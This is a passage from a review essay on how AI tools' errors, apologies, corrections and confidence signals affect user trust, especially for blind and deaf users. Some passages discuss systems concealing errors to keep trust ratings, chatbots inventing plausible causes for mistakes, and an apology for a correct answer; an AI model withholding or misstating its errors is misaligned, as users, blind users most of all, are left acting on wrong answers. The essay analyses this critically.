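Voice modes also cause trouble by interrupting some people before they finish speaking. The speaker notices this failure immediately, but that doesn't help them finish the sentence. Taheri and colleagues recommend that assistants wait for slow speakers.

Taheri and colleagues looked for people who had cut down their use of AI, and two of the 12 participants had. One has multiple sclerosis and an anxiety disorder, and had asked ChatGPT early on which jobs would suit their needs. It advised them, in effect, to get better at handling criticism. The participant found the answer relevant but prejudiced, and decided that ChatGPT "didn't pass the test". They still use it, but without an account, so that it can't build a profile of them. The other participant, who is blind, avoids asking AI about disability because they think it reproduces people's low expectations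 of disabled people. They also worry about what companies do with personal information.

These two people came closest in the study to abandoning AI after a failure, but both only restricted their use. An assistant had also misgendered the second person because of their name, which a correction could fix, but the two gave prejudice, low expectations and privacy as their reasons for holding back. The first said that more control over their data would help only "if AI were not so ableist", so a better memory of their condition would probably not lead them to use AI more.

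### Whether people are abandoning AI tools

Barak Ventura and colleagues regard the abandonment of AI tools as an untested hypothesis, but they cite anecdotal evidence that people give up digital apps at least as often as hearing aids. The studies above cannot show how often people abandon AI tools. Garg and colleagues accepted only regular users of AI tools, Kodandaram and colleagues interviewed regular users, and Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' participants all had experience with similar apps. People who gave up after a bad first week would not have qualified or would have had little reason to sign up. The field studies were also short, lasting from two hours for live video to two weeks for the diaries.

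People can lose access to a tool without choosing to abandon it. Microsoft discontinued Soundscape, an app that used sound to help blind people find their way outdoors, but kept Seeing AI. Barak Ventura and colleagues report strong community support for both apps, and Soundscape's users had not necessarily lost trust in it or found anything better. A community version now exists, and two of the eight people in Chang's study listed Soundscape among the apps they used.

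Barak Ventura and colleagues blame such decisions partly on large companies that use assistive tools to test technology for a wider market, though they do not show that this was Microsoft's reason. Someone who has spent months learning to travel with an app has good reason to ask whether the next one will last. Better accuracy would not resolve that doubt, because it is about whether to trust the maker.

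A record of use would need to separate cases where a tool was withdrawn from cases where the user decided to stop. Barak Ventura and colleagues propose counts at 30, 90 and 365 days. The 30-day count could catch people who give up after early failures, before learned non-use has had long to set in. The 90- and 365-day counts could show whether an app becomes part of daily life once the novelty has worn off. Even a year would miss the second peak in abandonment that Phillips and Zhao found after five years with a device. The 365-day count also would not distinguish the woman who stopped checking her app's answers from the person who takes three photos of every bottle.

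If researchers also recorded the date of each error, they could see whether people use an app less after it makes a mistake. Users' own reports would leave out the errors they didn't notice, so a sighted person would have to compare the app's answers with the photos, as Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues did, and continue for months.

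## Experiments on errors, apologies and corrections

In an experiment, researchers can plant errors instead of looking for them afterwards, as they had to with the app in the diary studies. They can then give some people an apology or a correction and give others nothing. But the sessions seldom last more than an hour or two, and many participants are paid volunteers who lose at most a small bonus if the system is wrong. Researchers did not set out to recruit disabled people for any of these experiments.

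### How people react to errors

In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. As Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) summarise the finding in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, people stop using fairly simple tools after even minor mistakes and penalise the tools more harshly than they would a human adviser. This may be because people want perfect predictions from an algorithm, according to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025). The 2015 article's title calls this avoidance erroneous, which is fair only if the algorithm does better than the alternative. A blind person who stops asking an app about medicine labels and asks a pharmacist instead may be making a good choice.

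Anthis and colleagues tested how errors affect people's willingness to use a generative AI tool. Their 577 American participants first watched the tool try to turn ten written instructions into diagrams and fail on one, three or five, depending on the group. Participants then saw new sketches and could pay to use the tool on each. They earned $0.50 each time it produced the right diagram from their own written instruction.

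The researchers asked people to bid for this opportunity to find out how much they valued it. After each bid, the computer drew a random price. Anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price, not their bid, and used the tool, while everyone else kept their money. Under these rules, people do best by bidding exactly what the opportunity is worth to them. Someone who values it at 25 cents but bids 35 would pay 5 cents too much if the price were 30. If they bid only 15 cents and the price were 20, they would miss the chance to use the tool for less than it was worth to them.

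The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids fell by less than the tool's record would justify. After one error, the tool offered a 90% chance of winning 50 cents, worth 45 cents on average. After five, it offered a 50% chance, worth 25 cents. Its value therefore fell by 20 cents, while bids fell by only 6. People who had seen five errors bid close to the tool's value, but those who had seen only one error bid far too little, perhaps because they disliked gambling or doubted that they could write a good instruction. No group saw a faultless tool, so the experiment can't show how much the first error reduced bids. It also had no human adviser for comparison, so it doesn't test whether people judge algorithms more harshly than humans.

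Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to damage trust more than errors on hard ones, because a tool that fails at something simple seems unpredictable. Bids averaged $0.23 after easy-task errors and $0.25 after hard-task errors, a difference that could well be chance (p = 0.16). The researchers suggest that both patterns were about equally easy to notice and learn. That would fit Lee and See's account, in which predictable faults harm trust less than erratic ones. A blind user might put up with an app that always fails on curved lids, because they would know when to ask someone else.

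Trust can also return more slowly than it fell without any prejudice against algorithms. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use a standard formula for the success rate a rational person should expect from an AI after seeing it succeed and fail:

p = (S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)

Someone who expects a tool to be right 80% of the time, and holds that opinion as firmly as if it rested on ten earlier answers, would lower their expectation to 8/11, or 73%, after one failure. They would then need four correct answers to return to 80%. Someone who started at 95% would need 19. In general, a person who starts out expecting a success rate of p₀ needs p₀/(1 − p₀) correct answers to recover from one failure, however firmly they held their starting opinion. So the more accurate people believe a tool to be, the longer a single error should affect their opinion of it.

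People did not change their minds as smoothly as the formula implies. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After every answer, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how accurate it would be in future. In 67.3% of 7,200 cases, their estimate did not change. On average, estimates changed by about half as much as the formula implies, but those that changed at all did so by nearly the full amount. Some people may have changed their minds too slightly to bother adjusting their estimate. Average trust after an error can therefore combine many people who report no change with a few who report a large one, and only those few have much trust to regain.

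### Corrections and apologies

For *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) recruited 120 people to chat for about 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot called Drew. After some small talk, Drew made a false statement about health, such as the claim that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later in the session, a third of the participants received a correction from Drew, a third from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, and a third from a webpage.

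The corrections reduced belief in the false statement by 2.6 to 3.0 points on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference between the groups. But people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when Drew made the correction, compared with 4.79 when Dr. Kerry made it and 4.76 when it came from the webpage, differences of about 0.6 standard deviations.

Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction preserved Drew's credibility, but they asked people to rate it only once, after the correction. They therefore can't tell whether trust in the self-correcting Drew fell, stayed the same or rose. The degrees of freedom in their tests also imply 102 participants, not 120. Still, the results suggest that if users are going to learn about an error anyway, a chatbot keeps more of their trust by telling them itself.

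Some participants took Drew's correction as a sign of honesty. Others thought it showed that Drew was improving, including one who said that "he learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". But the researchers had planned both the error and the correction, so Drew had not learned anything, and this participant had a mistaken reason to trust Drew's next answer.

A third party that corrects an error does not necessarily gain the trust that the original source loses. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule in a simulated session with a human adviser. In some versions the adviser overlooked an invalid course, and either the adviser or an AI assistant caught the mistake. Although everyone ended up with a valid schedule, people trusted the adviser less after an error and were less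 willing to use the adviser again. They did not trust the AI assistant more for catching the error. A blind person who checks one app against another may likewise lose trust in the first without gaining much in the second, though people may judge an app's errors differently from a human's.

People also care how an apology is worded. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people scripted conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and a user objected. Participants then chose between pairs of apologies, each followed by the same solution. The apologies were rote (a bare "I'm sorry"), empathic (focused on the harm to the user) or explanatory (giving a cause for the mistake). Participants generally preferred the explanatory apology, but they preferred the empathic one when the chatbot had suggested stereotypically female careers, and had no clear preference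 when it had invented a reference.

This experiment measured preferences, not trust. Every option included an apology and a successful fix, so it cannot show whether people would have been just as happy with the fix alone. The disabled participant who told Taheri and colleagues that they wanted advice rather than an apology might have been happy with just the fix. An explanation is also useful only if it is true. A chatbot can give a plausible cause for a mistake without having traced the real one. ChatGPT similarly apologised to the woman with the grapefruit spray for an answer that had been right.

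Apologies that offer only emotion may also repair trust less well in the long term. *AI Apology* (2024), a review, describes a model by Pak and Rovira in which this happens because an emotional appeal without real information engages people less. This is a theory, and a single-session experiment can't test the long-term part.

An admission can help even if it is vague. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved six puzzles with a robot that failed during three of them. The robot responded differently to each failure, in an order that varied between participants. After one, it carried on as if nothing had happened. After another, it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised for any trouble and asked the participant to make any necessary fixes. After the other, it named the fault, apologised and corrected any piece it had missed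 or misplaced. Average trust was 6.66 out of 7 before any failure and 5.69 after the first.

When the robot failed to grip a piece or put one in the wrong place, people trusted it more if it admitted the failure than if it ignored it. Trust did not differ significantly between the vague admission and the full diagnosis with a repair, though a study of 54 people could have missed a modest difference. When the robot only froze for 15 seconds, admitting it made no significant difference either. These participants could see the puzzle. A remark that something might have gone wrong would be more useful to a blind person, who could then ask someone to look, unless the robot made such remarks so often that people stopped listening.

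### How much trust an apology brings back

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) measured trust immediately before and after a robot apologised, which shows how much trust returned. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot that delivered foam bricks in one task and counted the remaining bricks in another. In each task the robot succeeded once and failed once. After failing, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The students rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each success, failure and apology.

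| Average trust | Delivering bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| Points lost through failure | 19.5 | 20.1 |
| Points regained after apology | 8.6 | 7.7 |
| Share of loss regained | 44% | 38% |

For the deliveries, how much trust came back depends on the starting point. Trust fell 19.5 points from its rating after a success and then rose 8.6 points, which is 44% of the loss. But before they had worked with the robot, the students had rated their trust at 65.3. The failure left trust 8.3 points below that rating, and the later rise made up the whole difference.

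Every student received the apology, so it is unclear how much trust would have returned without it. Some trust might have returned anyway because students were less annoyed about the failure by the next questionnaire.

Individual questionnaire items suggest that the apology mainly changed how friendly the robot seemed. After the apology for the failed delivery, ratings of its warmth and communication returned to the high 70s, while ratings of its competence and consistency rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. This was sensible, since the robot had not yet delivered another brick. But the questionnaire covers both kinds of quality, so an apology can raise a robot's trust score without convincing people that it will do the job. Among the five students with the most negative attitudes to robots, trust fell further after this apology, although five people are too few to establish a pattern.

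### Repeated failures

Most people who use an AI tool for long will see more than one error. Esterwood and Robert studied repeated failures in a virtual warehouse, where a person and a robot had to process ten boxes (Esterwood, 2023, *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*). The study had 240 participants, according to a news release from the University of Michigan School of Information (*Robot*, 2023). When the robot picked a box with the wrong serial number, it apologised, denied responsibility, gave an explanation or promised to do better. After three failures, none of these responses had fully restored people's opinion of the robot's ability or integrity, and denials did worst.

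This experiment cannot show that apologies and promises work at first and then stop working, because the researchers measured the robot's trustworthiness only once, at the end. The responses may not have worked fully even after the first failure. Esterwood and Robert measured trust after each failure in another experiment, which had 100 participants according to an abstract on the research portal CPS-VO. The responses had a significant effect only after the second failure. If repetition made them less effective, the effect should have been largest after the first.

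Full recovery of trust would not have been a good outcome, because a robot that picks three wrong boxes out of ten is unreliable. In the news release, Esterwood advises that robots should master a new task before they try to regain trust.

Promises are especially risky when a system may fail again. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Karli and colleagues in which a robot's promise to do better raised trust more than an explanation did. They also cite one by Nesset and colleagues in which a robot made a promise and then failed again, and trust fell further than when the robot had not responded to its failure.

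Whether the same fault recurs might also matter. Some of Tabatabaei's participants saw one kind of failure three times, and the others saw three different kinds. The robot seemed less intelligent to the second group after two failures, but the groups did not differ significantly in trust. Only 18 people saw the recurring fault, so the lack of a significant difference in trust is weak evidence against Lee and See's view that predictable faults do less harm.

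### Improvements and announcements of improvement

When people notice that a system's answers have improved, they have a reason to trust it again. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, asked 300 people to judge an AI's identifications of shapes or animals. Some of the shapes and animals were familiar, such as a rectangle or a cat, while others were obscure or invented, so that participants could not easily tell whether the AI was right. The AI was right 80% of the time in the first ten trials, 20% in the next ten and 80% in the last ten. Just before the last ten, participants saw an apology, a denial, a promise, a notice that the AI's model had been updated, or no message.

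People who saw no message regained only part of their trust. Those who read about an update ended up trusting the AI more than they had at the start. They rated it about 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who saw no message, and also significantly higher than people who saw a promise or a denial. Apologies led to the second-highest ratings, but the published comparisons include no significant difference between an apology and an update.

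This result shows that people find the announcement of a technical fix more convincing than a promise when better answers follow. Sen and Lee cite it as evidence that demonstrating an improvement is more persuasive than promising one, but the experiment didn't quite test that, because the AI's accuracy rose equally in all five groups and only the message differed. The announced update was fictional. The experiment also didn't test what happens when the answers stay bad.

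There is some evidence that actual repairs help restore trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Lane and colleagues in which robots that corrected their mistakes without asking permission restored trust better than robots that waited for approval or did not react. The renewed trust of the three Swedish men with implanted electrodes is another example.

Pareek's participants had to judge every answer, so they saw whether the AI had improved. People who have stopped using a device do not see whether it has improved, but announcing a fix could persuade them to try it again. If the fix does not work, they will have even less reason to believe the next announcement.

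Participants also judged the AI's answers about unfamiliar items by its performance on familiar ones. If the AI had just identified a familiar shape or animal correctly, the odds that they would accept its next answer about an unfamiliar one were about 1.6 times as high. A blind person can do something similar by asking an app about a tin whose contents they already know. This works only if the app is about as accurate on things they can check as on things they can't. In the app that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues studied, the first descriptions were much more accurate than the answers to questions, so anyone who judged the answers by the descriptions would have trusted the answers too much.

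### Telling people about errors they have missed

Disclosing an error can reduce trust immediately, because the user learns that the system was wrong. Sen and Lee cite research by Freitag and colleagues, which found that news media retractions made people's beliefs more accurate but reduced their trust. The usual argument for disclosure is that it protects trust later, since people will react worse if they discover the error themselves.

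The experiments support this argument only for errors that people discover. All of Sen and Lee's participants learned of Drew's mistake from someone, and Tabatabaei's participants could see the robot's failures. Neither experiment included people who never found out about an error, and a system that doesn't disclose its errors might keep all of those people's trust.

Whether disclosure preserves more trust therefore depends on how likely users are to discover an error without it. Suppose, using invented figures, that telling users about an error lowers their trust by 5 points and that finding out for themselves lowers it by 20. If they have a 25% chance of finding out, silence also lowers trust by 5 points on average, so disclosure preserves more trust when the chance is higher and silence does when it is lower. The same reasoning applies whenever discovery lowers trust more than disclosure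 does. Blind users miss many errors that a sighted person would notice, so a company that cared only about trust ratings would have the least reason to disclose errors to the people least able to find them.

A better argument for disclosure is that it can prevent harm. Someone who learns that an app misread the dose on a bottle can call the pharmacy before taking the medicine, whether or not they still trust the app. Some loss of trust may also be deserved. A user who is told that the app misread small print on a curved surface can be more careful with bottles and keep using it for letters. If an apology does not identify the error, the user has to guess which answers to doubt.

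Disclosure can also raise trust more than a system's accuracy justifies. Sen and Lee cite an experiment by Bluvstein and colleagues in which chat agents that corrected their own errors seemed more capable than agents that had made none. In Pareek's experiment, announcing an update raised trust above its original level, although the AI was no more accurate than in the first ten trials. Researchers would need to record whether people accept more of the right answers and reject more of the wrong ones after a disclosure to find out whether it helps. Pareek and colleagues recorded whether people agreed with each answer, but they compared the effects of the messages using trust ratings.

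To disclose an error, a system must also detect it. The researchers in these experiments scripted the errors, so the chatbot or robot could always correct the right one. A real app that reads out the wrong expiry date as fact has probably not detected its error. It may do so later, when the user sends a clearer photo or the maker releases a better model, but by then the user may already have eaten the food.

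## Experiments on stating uncertainty and on reliance over time

Unlike a later correction, a warning given with an answer reaches the user before they act on the answer. To give this warning, the app only needs to estimate how likely the answer is to be wrong. Whether the warning helps depends on how accurate that estimate is, how hard the answer is to check and how people interpret the warning.

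### Calibration and the cost of checking

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy at every level:

P(correct | stated confidence = c) = c

Researchers measure a system's calibration by grouping its answers by stated confidence and finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group, is the expected calibration error. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports this error for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in a puzzle game. The probabilities the model assigned to its own moves averaged 97%, but only 53% of the moves were right, which gives an error of 0.44.

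To be useful, a confidence signal has to differ between right and wrong answers, as well as being calibrated. An app that is right 80% of the time and states 80% confidence with every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell which fifth of the answers to doubt.

Suppose an app gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. It flags 30 answers as uncertain, and 15 of those are wrong. A user who checks only the flagged answers finds 15 of the 20 errors, while checking 30 answers at random would find about six. If the app flagged all 100 answers, the flags would not help the user choose which ones to check.

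Checking an answer is worthwhile if the effort it takes is less than the harm an error would do multiplied by the chance of an error. That chance is 15 in 30, or 0.5, for a flagged answer and 5 in 70, or about 0.07, for an unflagged one.

| Cost of a check ÷ harm of an error | Best policy without flags | Best policy with flags |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.07 | Check everything | Check everything |
| 0.07 to 0.2 | Check everything | Check flagged answers |
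| 0.2 to 0.5 | Check nothing | Check flagged answers |
| Above 0.5 | Check nothing | Check nothing |

The flags therefore change what a sensible user does only when the ratio is between about 0.07 and 0.5. Within that range, they save the user 70 unnecessary checks if the ratio is below 0.2 and prompt 30 extra checks if it is above 0.2.

Suppose that acting on a wrong answer wastes ten minutes. A sighted person who can check a label in six seconds has a ratio of 0.01 and should read every label. A blind person who needs three minutes to take more photos has a ratio of 0.3. Checking the 30 flagged answers takes this person 90 minutes, and the five missed errors waste 50, for a total of 140 minutes. Checking nothing would waste 200 minutes and checking everything would take 300, so the flags save at least an hour.

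If the same person has to wait six minutes for a sighted volunteer, the ratio is 0.6. Checking the flagged answers now takes up 230 minutes in all, compared with the 200 minutes lost by checking nothing. This person would save time by ignoring every warning, though it might look careless to an observer. If a stricter flag marked only 18 answers, 12 of them wrong, the checks would take 108 minutes and the eight missed errors would waste 80, or 188 in total. The stricter flag misses more errors, but its warnings are right often enough that checking them saves time.

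A wrong answer about a medicine label may do so much harm that the ratio is below 0.07 even when checking takes a lot of effort. The user should then check every label, because one in 14 unflagged answers is still wrong. These calculations also assume that a check always reveals the truth, which is often untrue of the methods available to blind people.

### Confident errors and what follows them

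A confident error misleads the user and gives them a reason to doubt the next confidence figure. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions with fictional premises, so they could not know the answers. Each question came with a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence. Participants decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision and then learned the truth. For one group, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong but had stated confidence of 70% or more. In the rest of the game, higher confidence went with correct answers.

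People who had seen the five confident errors bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw none. They judged the AI's answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89%. Another group, which saw five correct answers given with confidence of 40% or less, also bet less, but the drop was smaller.

Participants could also win by betting that the AI was wrong, so a small bet shows doubt that the confidence figure is informative, which is not quite the same as distrust of the answers.

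Bets did not recover during the game. In a follow-up that varied the number of confident errors, people who had seen five errors bet 5.4 cents on questions up to the 40th and 5.3 cents on the last 20. But their judgment improved. People who had seen nine errors judged 72% of answers correctly in the earlier period and 84% in the later one. They had relearned how to use the confidence figures but were still unwilling to bet much on them. After a single confident error, the estimated drop in bets was half a cent and could have been due to chance.

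Distrust also spread from one subject to another. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. Lee and See would prefer trust to vary more by function, but these participants could not know whether the same fault affected both subjects.

The average game took less than seven minutes, so the experiment can't show whether people would still be wary a week later. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might soften the reaction. But their participants had to keep answering questions, while someone who gave up on a real app would never see the 45 better answers.

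A field study by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Missing Pieces*, comes closer to everyday use. They gave 51 gig drivers for companies such as Uber and DoorDash a tool that recommended when to work and estimated their earnings, and measured the drivers' trust repeatedly as they used it. The first display gave average earnings for the week and for each hour. The second replaced the weekly figure with daily ones. The third added a pessimistic and an optimistic figure, based on the 10th and 90th percentiles of earnings. The fourth also changed the wording from "you will earn" to "a driver following this schedule will earn" on average.

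Ranges increased trust, although the researchers had expected them to reduce it by drawing attention to possible errors. One likely reason is that a range is harder to contradict. If the tool predicts $450 for a week and a driver earns $350, it seems to have been wrong by $100, but $350 is within a forecast of $300 to $600. A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile should contain the actual earnings about 80% of the time, so a driver who uses the tool for long enough can find out whether it is well calibrated.

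Trust also depended on whether drivers thought the estimates had been accurate. The daily figures and more cautious wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust was low. That is good only if the recommended hours did pay better. If they didn't, the cautious wording could have made drivers overlook a poor forecast.

A much larger experiment suggests that confidence labels matter less than seeing whether an answer is right. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots included a label, percentage or other sign of high or low confidence. People rated the accuracy of answers marked as high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and of those marked as low-confidence at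 3.62.

Participants then learned whether the answer was correct. Among those who had seen a confidence signal, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 points if it was wrong. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after high confidence and 0.41 points after low confidence. Trust therefore falls somewhat more when a wrong answer was given confidently, but most of the loss comes from the error.

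The researchers assigned high and low confidence without regard to whether the answer was right, so nobody could have used the signals to spot an error. People did not notice the signals much, but the experiment cannot show how much a reliable signal would help.

### What people take "confident" to mean

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users, who disagreed about what a confidence figure means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it as the proportion of the answer that was accurate, or the proportion that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its work, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Several switched between meanings during the interview. Even a perfectly calibrated figure of 85% could mislead a person who thinks it means somebody has verified the answer.

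In a 2024 experiment, Kim, Liao and colleagues compared ways for an AI model to express doubt. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) report in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on the model when it was wrong, and that an impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well. Poelitz and colleagues, summarising the same experiment, report that hedging lowered acceptance of the model's answers without making people's decisions more accurate. These summaries can both be right only if hedging also led people to reject more correct answers.

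Most of this research is in English. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked three AI models thousands of multiple-choice questions in five languages and told them to include a phrase such as "I think" or "I'm certain". When OpenAI's GPT-4o expressed near-certainty, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was wrong in about half of its near-certain answers across the five languages.

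GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese, where 59% of its phrases were weak, than in English, where about 4% were. The extra hedging may not protect Japanese speakers better. Rathi and colleagues showed bilingual people the beginnings of AI answers to hard geography questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. The same people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Hedges are more common in ordinary Japanese, so readers may see them more as politeness than as a warning.

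They were also more willing to rely on strongly worded answers, doing so 79% of the time in Japanese, compared with 66% in English averaged across all the bilingual groups. Rathi and colleagues multiply these shares by how often GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, which gives a 12% risk of relying on a confident error in Japanese and 7% in English. These estimates are rough because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia.

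People also tend to rely even more on an answer with no wording about certainty than on one worded as certain. Once an app flags doubtful answers, its users may assume that unflagged answers are guaranteed to be correct.

### Marking the doubtful part of an answer

A long answer may contain 20 correct statements and one wrong one, so a single confidence score for the whole answer is of little help. Villavicencio and colleagues compared three levels of detail in showing uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an AI answer. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, the second saw a single score for the whole answer, the third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and the fourth saw the answer with doubtful words shaded red. Everyone could follow links in the answer or search the web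 before deciding.

Shading uncertain words in red made people agree with the AI more often, 73% of the time compared with 67% for those who saw no uncertainty information. Agreement rose from 83% to 89% when the AI was right, but also from 52% to 57% when it was wrong. This may be because readers took the unshaded words as verified. The shading was also based on the probability the model gave each word as it wrote. This differs slightly from factual doubt, because a word's probability can be low when there are several good ways to phrase a true statement.

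The diagram reduced outside checking. People who saw it clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. One person who saw the diagram explained that the AI tool seemed to have summarised all the key information.

None of the three displays made people's final answers more accurate. Accuracy was 66% without uncertainty information and between 62% and 65% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. This makes it harder to tell whether the reduction in checking was harmful. Those who checked less were about as accurate, perhaps because web searches did not help much with such hard questions. One participant who described checking carefully and feeling very confident got only half the answers right. The displays also used different methods to estimate uncertainty, so the results do not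 isolate the effect of detail.

Uncertainty marks seem to work better when they are few, ranked and specific. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people to review two long AI answers, supposedly for a teammate to use, with at most five checks per answer. In one answer, every sentence was labeled as having low, medium or high support. For the other, people used the researchers' system, U-Lens, which listed doubtful claims in order of priority and explained what might be wrong with each, such as confusing two places.

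People used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on claims that were correct when they had the sentence labels, compared with 0.13 when they had U-Lens. They also finished faster with U-Lens, in 22 minutes instead of 29. Both displays used the same statistical model to estimate how well the text was supported, so much of the improvement probably came from how U-Lens presented the estimates. One participant objected to the sentence labels by asking, "what exactly are you questioning?" People's verdicts on the claims they checked were right 73% of the time with U-Lens and 63% with the labels, but with 18 people this difference could be due to chance.

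The drawback was that some participants stopped reading the unmarked text carefully. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". The researchers had chosen answers with a moderate number of errors, which suited a system that directs people to five of them. If an answer had only one error and U-Lens missed it, paying less attention to unmarked text would make people less likely to find it.

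### Hedges that depend on the model's own doubts

In many experiments, the researchers decide where the warnings go. Poelitz and colleagues instead tested warnings based on the AI's own uncertainty. In their puzzle, a human helper who can see the target pattern gives an AI worker instructions such as "place the pink spiral at the top left". The worker chooses from 24 similar-looking pieces, places one and reports back. The study's 210 participants read recorded exchanges from the helper's point of view and said whether they would accept each move. Only about 36% of the moves were right.

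| What participants had to go on | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges added only to wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges wherever the AI reported high uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

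People given only the original message could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped because it let them compare the piece with what they had asked for. Hedges on wrong moves helped further, even though the researchers added them to only about half of those moves. With both, people did about as well as those who could see the board.

No real system could place hedges that way, because it would have to know which moves were wrong. Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty were much less useful. They fell on wrong moves 69% of the time, only slightly above the roughly 64% of all moves that were wrong. When such a hedge fell on a right move, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that a poorly aimed hedge can do more harm than good. However, the differences in acceptance between these hedges and the description alone were not statistically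 significant, so the experiment is better evidence that such hedges fail to help than that they do harm.

In this experiment, GPT-4.1's confidence was well calibrated on average but was a poor guide to which moves were right. When the researchers asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, its average confidence was 55%, close to its accuracy of 53%. But in random pairs of one right and one wrong move, its confidence was higher for the right move only 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the moves that participants judged, it did no better than guessing. The flags in the example of 100 answers would score 78% on the same measure.

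The uncertainty the models reported was least useful where pieces looked alike. Adding similar pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but hardly changed the reported uncertainty. The models tended to choose a look-alike with almost as much confidence as the right piece. If image-description apps behave the same way, they will give the fewest useful warnings about tins and bottles that are easy to confuse, which are the ones a blind user most needs help with. The three models tested, the newest of which was GPT-5.5, also seldom asked for clarification. When given images of the puzzle, they asked on 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions.

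### Signals for blind and deaf users

By showing how several descriptions of the same image differ, an app can indicate uncertainty without having to estimate it. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* tested this with 15 blind people, most of whom already used several AI tools. For each of nine images, they had up to four minutes to point out anything in the description that seemed unreliable. They got either a single description, a list of nine from three AI models run three times each, or one text in which software had combined the nine. The combined text included alternatives, such as a chair that is "red, pink, or magenta", and a summary of agreements and disagreements.

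People pointed out 0.53 unreliable claims per image with a single description, 2.24 with the list and 2.62 with the combined version, 4.9 times the single-description figure. Leaving aside matters of opinion, 88% of the claims they doubted in the combined version were false or speculative, compared with 78% for the single description, so they were not simply doubting everything. But people also had more errors to find in nine descriptions than in one, so the 4.9-fold increase doesn't mean they would catch 4.9 times as many errors in the description an app normally gives them.

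People given only one description had little to help them judge its accuracy. They most often doubted it because it lacked detail. One participant considered a description of a chart very reliable because it used no tentative language, although it was among those with the most factual errors. When people were given several descriptions, nearly all their doubts came from inconsistencies, but these sometimes misled them too. One woman doubted a correct statement about Romania because only some of the models had mentioned it.

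Average ratings of reliability fell from 5.78 out of 7 for a single description to 3.93 for the combined version. The drop was probably an improvement, because the researchers had chosen images that were blurred, ambiguous or hard for AI models to interpret. They did not include easy images, so the study cannot show whether ratings would stay high for reliable descriptions.

The extra text also takes time to hear. A screen reader presents text in order, and 13 of the 15 participants found the list of nine descriptions too much to process. Eleven preferred the summary to every other format. Most of the images participants brought to try at the end involved high stakes, such as health information or the path of a tornado. The summary may still take too long for a quick question about a tin of soup.

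Deaf and hard-of-hearing people face a similar problem with automatic captions, and they have less time to react. Captioning software could mark the words it may have misheard. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone speaks 150 words a minute, 5% of the captioned words are wrong and the software marks 10%. The reader would then see 15 marked words a minute, at least half of them correct, while trying to follow the conversation. Interrupting a lecturer to check a word is also harder than asking a friend to repeat it. The red words in the medical experiment are a reason for caution about marking captions, though those readers could reread the text and caption readers usually can't.

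### How good a signal has to be

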